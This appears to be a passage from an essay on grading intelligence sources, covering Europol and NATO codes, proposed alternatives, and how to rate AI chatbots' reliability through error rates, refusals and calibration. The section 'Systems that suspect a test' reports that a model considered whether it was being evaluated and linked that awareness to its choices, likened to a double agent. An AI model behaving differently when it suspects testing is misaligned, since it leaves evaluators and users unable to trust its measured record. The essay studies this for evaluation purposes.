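| X: reliability cannot be assessed | 4: not known personally to the source and cannot be corroborated |

The information codes are close to the first four levels of 5x5x5. None of them covers information that an officer suspects is false, so a known liar's first-hand story could be graded C2. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of reports for an A, so a source with two true reports out of two could get an A, while one with 199 out of 200 would normally get a B.

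As far as possible, the country that supplies the information chooses the codes. If Europol thinks a code is wrong, it can propose a correction but can't make one without that country's agreement. The regulation also makes the country responsible for the quality of the personal data it supplies. Article 29 is in the chapter on data protection, presumably because a bad report can harm the person it names.

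If information arrives without codes, Europol tries to grade it using what it already knows. If Europol and the supplier can't agree on a grade, Europol must use X for the source and 4 for the information. The X is reasonable, but the 4 could be false, because it means that the source did not know the information personally, and the source may have seen everything. The information scale needs a code like X for information that can't be assessed.

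An older version of the codes, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU police intelligence handling codes*, used D instead of X. The change makes it harder to mistake a source of unknown reliability for the least reliable kind. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, also asked what happens when a weak source code is combined with a 4. Article 29 doesn't specify this, and it sets no minimum grade for information that Europol stores.

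The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2026) would replace the whole regulation, but its Article 99 would keep the same codes and the default of X and 4.

### Whether officers grade consistently

There appears to be no published inspection, audit or study of how consistently British officers grade intelligence under either scheme. The military experiments tested different scales, and the Western Australian researchers collected no grades in their interviews. In training slides, the BVI Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator of the British Virgin Islands, expresses only the hope that 3x5x2 "should mean uniformity".

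Forces may have some unpublished evidence. Under the 2010 guidance, forces should regularly check samples of records, and HMPPS has audit standards for prison intelligence units on its intranet. But checking that an officer filled in a form correctly doesn't show whether another officer would have chosen the same grade. Normal review is unlikely to show this either, because under the College's earlier guidance, intelligence units were to accept the original grades unless there was an obvious problem.

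Even a rise in agreement after the change would not prove that 3x5x2 was better. Suppose two officers grade the same 100 sources under 5x5x5 and agree on 60. In another 25 cases, they split between A and B or between C and D. Because 3x5x2 merges each of these pairs into one grade, they would agree on 85 under the new system, although neither had become a better judge of sources. The reader would also lose any useful information in the distinctions between the merged grades.

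A fair test would have officers grade the same real reports, some using one scheme and some the other, and then compare the grades with what investigators later established. It should also measure how well readers could use the grades to pick out the true reports. Without such a test, the claim that the simpler scheme improved police grading is unproven.

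## Proposals to change the NATO scales

British police forces have changed their grading scheme, but NATO's 2016 manual kept the six letters and six numbers. Researchers have proposed alternatives since the 1970s. Their proposals differ most in how they treat a report that comes from a reliable source but conflicts with information already on file.

Suppose a harbour pilot has reported on ship movements for six years. The service has checked 40 of his reports and found 39 true, so it rates him A. He now reports that the navy's fuel tanker left without an escort. A frigate escorted the tanker on all 18 earlier sailings in the file, so his claim conflicts with known behaviour and the service rates the report A4.

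Officers may seldom give a rating of A4. Icard lists it among the ratings nobody used in the 1968 field exercises, though officers may have had little occasion to use it there.

### One probability for each report

Samet proposed replacing both grades in the report with the probability that the report is true. The officer would base this probability on everything the service knows: the source's record, other reports that agree or disagree, the situation, and the time and place.

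For the tanker, the officer might begin with the earlier sailings. The rule for estimating a source's reliability from a short record also works here. With no unescorted sailings out of 18, the chance of one is (0 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 5%. Suppose the pilot would report "no escort" 90% of the time if there was none, and 3% of the time if there was one, because a frigate without lights is easy to miss at night. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 30:

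1/19 × 30 = 30/19, a probability of about 61%

The report goes out marked 61%. The service still keeps the pilot's record, but uses it to manage its sources and to estimate how likely reports are to be true when it has no other information. Samet thought it might also be worth keeping separate records for different subjects.

Replacing the two ratings with a single numerical probability that a report is true would remove the need to guess what "doubtful" means. The estimates that captains in Samet's study gave for neighbouring grades on the old scales were 17.5 percentage points apart on average, and Samet thought officers could make finer distinctions with numbers. Officers would also no longer have to judge reliability and credibility separately, which most of the captains said they could not do.

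A small majority of the captains, 21 of 37, wanted a single scale. When asked what form it should take, 18 chose numbers with words, 11 chose numbers alone and 8 chose words alone. Adding words could bring back some of the old confusion, because people disagree about what some words mean. In one study that Icard cites, 90% of participants agreed that "probably" meant about 75%, but only 53% agreed that "possibly" meant about 50%.

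Some people at NATO had already argued for numbers, which they said would suit both paper and computer systems and mean the same in every language. Samet cites a February 1970 letter in which NATO's Assistant Chief of Staff for Intelligence proposed the subject for a working party on intelligence procedures. The 2016 manual shows that NATO did not make the change, and there appears to be no published record of any service replacing both grades with a probability.

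Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to write accurate probabilities. About 60% of the reports that a well-calibrated officer marks 60% will turn out to be true. Checking an officer's calibration takes many reports. Of 100 reports that a perfectly calibrated officer marked 60%, and that were later confirmed or disproved, anywhere from 50 to 70 could be true by chance. Samet suggested training officers with feedback on their results, and wanted laboratory and field comparisons with the old scales before anyone adopted a new one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

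The number would also go out of date. Suppose a fisherman independently reports on Monday that the tanker was alone, and his report has a ratio of 10. The probability rises to 94%, but copies of the pilot's report still show 61%. If the officer marks the fisherman's report 94%, a reader who treats the two figures as separate evidence will count the pilot's report twice. Samet's probability is in effect a rating of the claim, so every report of the same claim should carry the same figure.

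Two allied services might also mark the report differently, one at 61% and the other at 20%, and both could be right given their own files. Each would understand the other's number but could not use it without knowing what it was based on. A bare 61% does, however, protect the pilot better than an A4, because it does not reveal that the service has a first-rate source in the harbour.

### Questions suited to the report

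Irwin and Mandel (2019) object to using one "all-purpose" scale for everything from a paid informant to an intercepted signal. They would replace it with guidance that varies with the context. They also want collectors and analysts to work together, and to re-evaluate reports as new information comes in. Like Samet, they favour a numerical probability, so their questions are partly a way to arrive at one.

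For the tanker, the officer's questions might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the source know? | He watched from the pilot boat, half a mile away in the dark |
| What could he have missed? | A frigate without lights, or one waiting outside the harbour |
| Does his record cover this kind of claim? | Only partly; he has often reported departures but never escorts |
| Does he have a reason to mislead? | None known; the service pays him the same whatever he reports |
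| How strong is the evidence against him? | 18 sailings, but the last was four months ago |
| What would settle it? | A photograph of the frigate's berth on Sunday morning |

For an intercepted order, the officer would ask other questions, such as whether the translation was right and whether the sender knew someone was listening.

The pilot's answer about what he could have missed is probably the most useful. He can report that no frigate left the harbour with the tanker, but he can't rule out that one joined it at sea. The officer should therefore narrow the claim to what the pilot saw, a change that neither the A nor the 4 would have prompted.

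Questions can also cover things that officers care about but the two scales omit. Icard reports that in the 1978 study in which Army personnel rated messages on 50 scales, credibility accounted for 57% of a message's judged quality, relevance for 19% and directness for 6%.

There is little evidence that questions improve grading. The Army's failed flow chart also consisted of questions, but they were the same for every report and led to the old grades, so it was a poor test of this proposal. Kelly and colleagues mention Irwin and Mandel's list only as a subject for future research.

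The method is slower than writing two characters, and would suit an officer with three important reports better than one with three hundred routine ones. Two services that ask different questions would also struggle to compare their answers, unless both finish with a probability. The written answers put the source at risk, since a detail such as "half a mile away on the pilot boat" could identify him. A service could keep the answers on file and send out only the result, but readers would lose most of the benefit.

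No service appears to have replaced its grades with a list of questions like this. The information grade in the British 3x5x2 scheme does include one such question, which is how the source knows the information.

### Nine types of message

In *Facts versus Interpretations in Intelligence*, Icard argues that both NATO grades are interpretations, even though NATO tells officers to keep facts apart from interpretations. Icard proposes adding a description of the message itself, based on whether its content is true and whether its source is honest.

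Content is true if it matches the facts, false if it doesn't, and indeterminate if it is too vague to be clearly either. Honest sources report exactly what they believe, dishonest sources report the opposite, and imprecise sources are evasive. Combining the three kinds of content with the three kinds of source gives nine types, which Icard ranks from best to worst. The table gives an example of each from the harbour.

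| Rank | Icard's name | Content | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A true, honest message) | True | Honest | He saw no escort and reports none; there was none |
| 2 | Error-avoidance | Indeterminate | Honest | Unsure what he saw, he reports "little protection" |
| 3 | Omission | True | Imprecise | No frigate left with the tanker, as he reports, but he avoids mentioning one outside |
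| 4 | Misinformation | False | Honest | He missed an unlit frigate and reports no escort |
| 5 | Mixed | Indeterminate | Imprecise | He reports "little protection" and avoids further questions |
| 6 | Subjective lie | True | Dishonest | He thinks he saw a frigate and denies it, but it was a merchant ship |
| 7 | Dissimulation | False | Imprecise | There was a frigate; he hints that there wasn't, without saying what he saw |
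| 8 | Half-truth | Indeterminate | Dishonest | He saw a frigate close by and reports "little protection" to mislead |
| 9 | Objective lie | False | Dishonest | He saw the frigate and reports no escort |

Icard ranks an honest mistake above a lie that happens to be true, because the liar meant to deceive. This ranking makes sense for deciding whom to trust next time. But a captain planning to intercept a tanker needs accurate information, and would rather have the true report even if its source meant to deceive.

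The main difficulty is that the officer seldom knows whether the tanker had an escort, which is what the service is trying to find out, or what the pilot was thinking. If the service knew both, it would not need to grade the report.

In a later paper, which also contains the logic for combining the two grades, Icard proposes grouping the existing ratings to avoid this problem. A to C count as honest, D and E as dishonest, 1 to 3 as true, and 4 and 5 as false. F corresponds to an imprecise source and 6 to indeterminate content. The scores from the logic then put the nine combinations of these groups in the same order as Icard's ranking.

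But the grouping classes the A4 report as "misinformation", meaning a false report from an honest source. On the figures above, the pilot's report has a 61% chance of being true, so the label is more likely wrong than right. The treatment of F and 6 is also flawed. "The tanker had a crew of eleven" is precise, but it gets a 6 if the service has never collected anything on the crew. Likewise, an F source may be frank with an officer who has never met him.

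The types would be more useful after the service has learned what happened. If the frigate did sail, the pilot's record could show whether he made a mistake or lied. A count of true and false reports does not show this. Before then, an officer could give a probability for each likely type, such as 61% for a true and honest report, 34% for an honest mistake and 5% for a lie. The service would need a second observer if the pilot was mistaken, but would need to investigate him if he lied.

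Filling in nine types takes longer than grading, and a note that a source may be lying could cause trouble if the source saw it. Allies would also need to agree on what counts as evasive. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers can use the types consistently, and no service appears to have adopted them.

Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing Icard's types with the present scales for consistency and usefulness. They also think doctrine should explain how a report's judged accuracy bears on whether to use it, which would be a modest change. Their 2025 experiments contribute to SAS-189, a NATO research group on anticipatory intelligence that co-author David Mandel co-chairs. As of late 2026, the group does not seem to have publicly proposed replacing the scales.

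### Asking several people

Mandel and Irwin (2024) suggest having several people evaluate the same information and combining their answers. Suppose five officers separately judge the chance that the tanker report is true, and answer 35%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 85%. The combined estimate is the average, 60%. A reader who also sees the range learns that the officers disagreed, which a single officer's A4 rating would not show.

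Pooling estimates reduces the error that comes from differences between graders. The estimates Samet's captains gave for a report marked 4 had a standard deviation of 16 points. If five graders differed by that much and their individual errors were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be 16 / √5, or about 7 points. Averaging does not reduce an error they all make. If the navy changed its escort policy last month and nobody in the service knows, all five estimates will be too low.

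An experiment from 2019 on a related task gives some support. Trained raters scored the quality of hypothetical intelligence products, and the scores of individual raters were unreliable, while averages over a group had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three raters. A standard formula shows why a few people can make such a difference:

reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

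Here *n* is the number of raters and *R* is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the products. If *R* is 0.5, three raters together have a reliability of 0.75, though their scores can be consistent and still be wrong.

Averages also go wrong when people hold different evidence. Suppose one officer has the pilot's report and another has a radar track that also shows the tanker alone. The two pieces of evidence are independent and each has a ratio of 30, so both officers arrive at 61%, which is also their average. But the two pieces together give odds of 900 to 19, or about 98%. A service could avoid this by having the officers write down their estimates separately, share what they know, and then estimate again.

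The main drawback of pooling is the time it takes, since five people do the work of one. That would be easier to justify for a warning of war than for a routine sailing. More people would also have to see the pilot's file, which would increase the danger to him. Using graders from several allied services could improve comparability, but those services would then have to share the evidence. No service is publicly known to grade incoming reports this way.

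### Describing the source in words

A grader could also replace the A with a sentence: "A pilot with a six-year record of accurate reports on ship movements watched the tanker leave from half a mile away at night." This would give the reasons for the judgment, which the codes hide, their main fault. US intelligence agencies already describe sources in writing when they publish analysis, under Intelligence Community Directive 206 of 2015. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, the directive is meant to help readers assess the quality and scope of the sources and find the originals. It covers finished analysis, so it does not replace the grades on raw reports. Descriptions take longer to write and translate than a letter, and computers can't sort them as easily. They can also reveal who the source is. If the harbour has only four pilots, the grader might have to write "a reliable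 source with direct access", which adds little to an A. The directive shows that a large intelligence community can work with written descriptions, but not that readers judge reports more accurately with them.

### The case for keeping two grades

Samet gave two reasons for replacing the two grades with one figure: readers pay more attention to the number than the letter, and the two grades usually go together. But the number did not dominate overall in the experiments by Kelly and colleagues. And even if the grades match on most reports, a reader needs both for the ones where they don't.

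In Samet's study, the captains put the chance that an A4 was true at 55% on average, and the chance for an E2 at 56%, so the two reports would look almost the same if each were given a single probability. But an A4 is a strange report from a good source, so an officer should ask the source what he saw and look for other evidence of a change. An E2 is a likely story from a source who has often been wrong, and hearing more from him would probably not help.

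The difference also matters when new facts arrive, because a reader with only the percentages cannot tell which claims will change. Suppose a second report, from an unreliable informant, says that a fuel barge came on Friday. That was already 61% likely from the file, and the informant would have said so whether or not it was true, so the report has a ratio of 1. It is therefore marked 61%, the same as the pilot's report of the tanker. If the service then learns that the pilot and the informant were both out of town on the nights in question, the claim about the tanker falls back to 5%, while the claim about the barge stays at 61%.

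With two grades, the officer can correct one without changing the other. If the pilot turns out to be working for the other side, the officer changes the letter and keeps the 4. If a photograph shows that the frigate was in dry dock all weekend, the number improves but the pilot is still graded A. If the photograph raises the chance of an unescorted sailing from 5% to 50% before the pilot's report is counted, his report then raises it to about 97%.

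This is a reason to separate the two kinds of evidence, which the present letters and numbers do badly. An officer could instead write "61%, up from 5%". The reader would get the probability that Samet wanted, see that the doubt comes from the file, and be able to work out the pilot's ratio of 30 by dividing the odds after his report by the odds before it. But the officer would have to make two estimates, which may both be poor. This format is also untested, as is the claim that readers revise their judgments better with two grades than with one.

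## Giving an AI system a reliability grade

A reliability letter is useful only if a source's past reports are a guide to its next one. For that to be true, the source must not have changed, the new questions must resemble the old ones, somebody must have checked the earlier answers, and the source must behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A harbour clerk who has watched the same pier for ten years roughly meets these conditions, except that people check few of his reports. AI systems are much easier to check, but they meet the other three conditions less well.

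In 2020, Lai and colleagues applied the NATO grades to systems that help staff check identities, and noted that the reliability of such a system's advice depends on its sources. So before grading a chatbot, someone has to decide whether the letter grade also covers the chatbot's sources.

### The model, the product or the document

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot who is leading in a US Senate race, and it reports a poll with a four-point lead. A polling firm wrote the report on the poll, the chatbot's search tool found it, and the trained program inside the chatbot, called the model, summarised it. The report, the model and the chatbot as a whole could each deserve a different reliability grade.

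On 20 October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls had already appeared in AI answers about 15 races in that year's midterm elections. The chatbots may have summarised the polls correctly. Major poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had also included the firm's numbers, so a careful human researcher could have repeated them too.

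The error began with the document. Wedgewood had first appeared in June, so it deserved an F until its record was checked and an E after the admission. Marking down the chatbot for each of the 15 races would count its reliance on one fabricator as 15 separate mistakes. The chatbot's grade should reflect how well it chooses sources and how accurately it repeats them, as would the grade of a clerk who passes on a dockhand's story.

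The product can also differ from the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a plan to show American ChatGPT users voting and registration details from a partner, Democracy Works. ChatGPT can also search the web. An answer about a polling station may therefore depend little on what the model learned in training.

Software developers can often reach the same model through a separate interface, without everything the company adds for the public. Researchers who tested five models on election questions in January 2024 used such interfaces. They warned in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers don't always match those on the chatbots' websites.

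Settings matter as well. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a page titled *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that gives results for "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". "Max" is an effort setting. "Default fallback" presumably means that another model takes over some requests. If so, even this precise name covers two sources.

For most readers, the product is the right thing to grade because it is what they use. The grade should include the version, effort setting, date and whether search was on. Any document that an answer relies on needs its own grade, which readers can assign only if the answer cites the document.

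### A source that keeps changing

Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of its general ranking on 27 October, with a score of 58. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 65. The ranking mostly measures ability, not reliability, but the new release shows how quickly a letter grade for the reliability of "Claude" could come to describe a system that many people no longer use.

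Under the American definitions that Kantor and colleagues reproduce, a new version of an AI system should start at F, even if the company's older models have long records. By Icard's definition, an old version would also get an F on any subject it hadn't been tried on.

As with a new informant, the grader can make a better guess by looking at similar sources, in this case the previous version. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 test questions right. The grader could count this as only 20 earlier answers, 18 of them right, so that it matters on the first day but not for long. If the new version then gets 70 of 100 right, its estimated reliability is:

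(18 + 70) / (20 + 100) = 73%

If the grader gave all 1,000 old answers full weight, the estimate would be 970 / 1,100, or 88%, and would mostly reflect a system the company has replaced.

Newer versions are not always more reliable. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers to questions about the news, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate could rise without any loss of knowledge in the models, for example if the chatbots declined fewer questions, or searched the web more and found false articles there.

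An AI product can also change while its name stays the same. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, which covers tests from 2025 and 2026, found that the output of Google's AI changed over time, more on some topics than on others. A human source's habits can change too, but a change to an AI product can affect all its users at once.

### One average for different questions

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on nine tenths of the questions people ask, and 59% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is:

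0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and 41 of these are among the 100 answers to the harder questions. Someone who asks a harder question expecting a 5% chance of error faces a 41% chance. If each letter from A to E covers 20 percentage points of accuracy, the system gets an A overall but a C on the harder questions.

This matters more because people ask different mixtures of questions. An analyst who already knows the easy answers will mostly ask hard questions. If half of the analyst's questions are hard, the system will be right 79% of the time, even though the system has not changed.

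A small test can miss a system's weakness on hard questions. If 100 test questions include 10 hard ones and the system gets 6 of those right, its accuracy on hard questions could plausibly be between 31% and 83%. If it gets 59 of 100 hard questions right, the range narrows to 49–68%.

Results from real systems also vary by subject. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models from three companies each led at least one field, so the best system overall was not the best in every field.

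But *HalluHard* (2026) found that a model's tendency to make things up did not seem to depend on the subject. The researchers used the same question templates for obscure facts and for invented ones, in art, geography, history, research papers and science.

These findings are compatible, because a system can answer more questions correctly in one subject than in another and still guess equally often when it can't answer. Suppose that, in every subject, it declines half of the questions it can't answer and gets the other half wrong. In geography it can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, so it gives 5 wrong answers, and 95% of the answers it gives are right. In local election law it can answer only 40 of 100, so it gives 30 wrong answers, and 57% of the answers it gives are right.

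It is useful to divide the questions by length of answer as well as by subject. *HalluHard* also found that models declined to answer far more often when they had to give a short answer than when they wrote at length. A good record on short quiz questions is therefore weak evidence that a ten-page briefing on the same subject will be reliable.

The wording of a question can also affect how reliable an AI system's answer is. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six fairly small models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what such a term meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Analysts usually assume a term exists and ask what it means, so the higher rate is probably closer to their experience.

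Testers have started to measure directly whether a model's decision stays the same when someone rewords the options, reorders them or negates the question. An index published by Artificial Analysis includes such a test. If the decision changes, the model's record on one wording won't predict its answer to another.

### Questions the system declines

A clerk who doesn't know whether the boats came sends no report, and his record doesn't suffer. It seems fair to treat an AI system that declines a question the same way, but the share of questions it declines can greatly change its grade. All four models in the table got 39% of the questions right. The two pairs of models took different tests, so one pair should not be compared with the other. I calculated the remaining figures from the published rates.

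| Model and test | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, *AA-Omniscience* | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high), *AA-Omniscience* | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *KGHaluBench* | 39% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B, *KGHaluBench* | 39% | 59% | 3% | 40% |

A reader who got an answer from Gemma was more likely to be misled than one who got an answer from Llama, but a grader who counted only right answers would give both models in each pair the same letter.

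A system could earn an A by answering only the easiest questions, so its grade should be reported with the share of questions it declines. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *PhantomBench* found that models that often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

The published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare because their definitions differ. Gemma's 59% in *KGHaluBench* is a share of all questions. Grok's 64% in *AA-Omniscience* is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is why only 39% of its responses in the table are wrong.

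More recent models can do far better. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2026 among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If the rate is still defined the same way, at least 95% of the answers the model gave were correct. The improvement on the 2025 figures is only approximate because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between.

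### Checking thousands of answers

The best argument for grading AI systems by their record is that testers can ask them as many questions as they like. The harbour clerk has 20 checked reports after years of work, so his reliability could be between 70% and 97%. A system that answers 5,900 of 10,000 questions correctly on one subject is between 58% and 60% reliable on similar questions. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study that collected 16 million AI responses about elections.

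Testers can also choose questions at random from those with known answers. This avoids the problem that a service can often confirm the clerk's true reports but can't refute the false ones. Testers can finish the test before anyone relies on the system, as with a new radar, and repeat it after every update.

The questions with known answers may not be the ones that matter to the reader. If an analyst wants to know what the navy will do next week, a system's record on world capitals is little help in judging its answer. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which lets it repeat the answers from memory. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from its knowledge test, along with those that had become too easy, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

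Mistakes in the answer key matter more as systems improve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail an exact-match test simply because the key doesn't list it. If a system is right 97% of the time but the key rejects 3% of its right answers, the test will show an error rate of about 6%, twice the real one.

Thousands of answers can also contain less evidence than they seem to. If a system repeats the same fabricated poll in answers about 15 races, those mistakes have a common cause. The usual calculation treats them as independent and so gives too narrow a range for the system's reliability.

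### A test on voting information

A test before the November 2026 midterms shows how much these choices matter. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe how the firm Dewey Digital asked seven AI products common questions. The firm copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they should resemble what voters ask.

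In an October sample, 13.9% of seven AI chatbots' answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged an error rate of about 7%. A single grade for "AI chatbots" would have been much too high for Claude and Copilot and too low for most of the others.

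The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A voter might reasonably care more about that figure than about the 13.9%.

Across all the questions in the study, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. This lower figure doesn't prove that the systems were worse on voting rules, because the 13.9% for those questions also includes outdated answers. For the same voting questions, 32% of attempts in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% in English. A grade based on English questions would not have shown Spanish speakers this higher failure rate.

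Error rates like these apply to the products voters use only if the testers accessed those products the way voters do. A test through a developer interface could miss some of what the company adds to the public version, and the grade would then apply to something closer to the underlying model.

The best way to find out how much the interface matters would be to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publish both sets of answers. The October rates could also go out of date as soon as a company updates its product.

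Other tests that year gave higher figures. In May, nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The products, questions and standards differed, and an answer can be incomplete without being wrong. So the gap between 14% and 36% doesn't show that chatbots improved between May and October.

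### Systems that suspect a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. A grader would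 need both estimates to correct the model's record.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time when it detects a test, perhaps because it checks its work more carefully, and 90% of the time otherwise. If it detects every test, its measured accuracy will be about 97% whether it is asked 100 questions or 100,000, and the larger test will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

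The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from tests of the model's conduct, so they don't show that its factual answers change in this way. There is less reason to expect a difference on a question about a voting deadline than on a task where the model could break a rule. The double agent who earns a good record before his one important lie is a closer comparison for conduct.

The safest check is to take a random sample of the system's answers to real users and find out whether they were right. This is slower than a standard test and raises privacy problems, but it tests the system on the questions people actually ask, which partly addresses the problem of averages.

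### One letter, many letters or an error rate

The table shows three ways to publish the record of the system that is right 99% of the time on common questions and 59% on harder ones. The figures assume a test with 100 answers to harder questions.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| One letter | A |
| A letter for each subject and version | Version 4.1: A for common questions, C for harder ones |
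| A published error rate | Version 4.1 with search, October: 41 of 100 answers to harder questions were wrong; it declined 12 others |

The single letter is the worst choice because it hides the one fact that someone with a harder question needs. People would also remember it after the company had replaced version 4.1.

Separate letters are much better, and a busy reader can take them in quickly, but the meaning of each letter is still uncertain. Samet's captains put the chance that a report from a C source was true anywhere from 40% to 80%. A figure such as "41 of 100" would have been easier for them to interpret.

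Intelligence services also have reason to use a short code, because a detailed record could expose a source such as the harbour clerk. A chatbot's identity doesn't need protecting, so its testers can usually publish their retired questions, the answers and the marking rules for other people to check the grade.

Both detailed formats need a lot of testing. A tester who covers 7 products, 20 subjects and 3 settings, with 4 new versions of each product a year, would need 1,680 records a year. With 100 questions for each record, the tester would have to mark 168,000 answers a year, only slightly more than the 151,872 that Dewey Digital had analysed by late October. This is realistic for AI systems, although no service could do it for its human sources.

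Testing would have to continue for as long as people use the systems. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for this in politics, and Chara Podimata, who co-wrote the MIT study, wants similar research at every US election. Between tests, readers can at least see how old an error rate is if it is published with the test date and the system's version.

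The error rate seems the best format to publish, if it comes with the share of questions declined and a definition of what counts as wrong. Readers can work out a letter grade from the rates, but not the other way round. Neither format would show whether a particular answer was one of the 41.

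## Grading a single AI claim and choosing who grades it

A reader can't grade a single answer from an error rate, but can ask the system how sure it is or have the answer checked by a person, another AI system or a program that verifies proofs.

Asking a source how confident it is takes little effort, and it works even when nobody has the time or the documents to check the claim. But the NATO scheme has no place for self-reported confidence, so if the harbour clerk says he is 90% sure that two patrol boats docked, neither grade includes that figure. The figure is useful only if the officer knows how often the clerk is right when he says he is 90% sure.

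### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If an AI system answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score measures how far each stated confidence was from what happened. For one answer it is:

(stated confidence − result)²

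The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score for a whole test is the average, and lower is better. Here each right answer scores 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81:

(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25

The table shows what the system would have scored if it had given the same 100 answers but stated its confidence differently.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Brier score |
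|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 70% | 0.25 |
| 70% for every answer | 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% for every answer | 70% | 0.25 |
| 90% for 60 answers and 40% for the other 40 | 90% and 40% | 0.15 |

Stating 90% for every answer is no better than stating 50% for every answer. The system in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but the reader learns only its error rate because every answer has the same figure. The last system is the most useful because a reader with little time can check the 40 doubtful answers and accept the other 60, of which about six will be wrong.

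A reader who has seen the test results can easily correct for steady overconfidence, for example by treating a stated 90% as 70%. No correction helps if the system states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so researchers also measure how well stated confidence separates the two. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A system scores 0.5 if its stated confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

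### Measurements on recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

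Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time, but their answers were not necessarily less accurate than guesses. A perfectly calibrated system that is right with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.1875 for the guesser but 0.21 for a system that is right 70% of the time. So the score can favour a system that guesses at random and states its low confidence accurately over one that is usually right.

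*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a company study, gave models a task closer to an analyst's work, answering 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents. When GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90%, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 81% to 83% of the time. For Claude Fable 5's answers above the same threshold, confidence averaged about 94%, and 89% to 95% were right.

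Sánchez also gave the models an easier test, reading values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence again averaged 98%, but this time it was right 97% of the time. Someone who had checked its calibration on charts would have trusted it too much on the documents, where it was less accurate.

Other models err in the opposite direction. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. The Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are shares of all answers, so they don't show how often a model is wrong when it states at least 80%.

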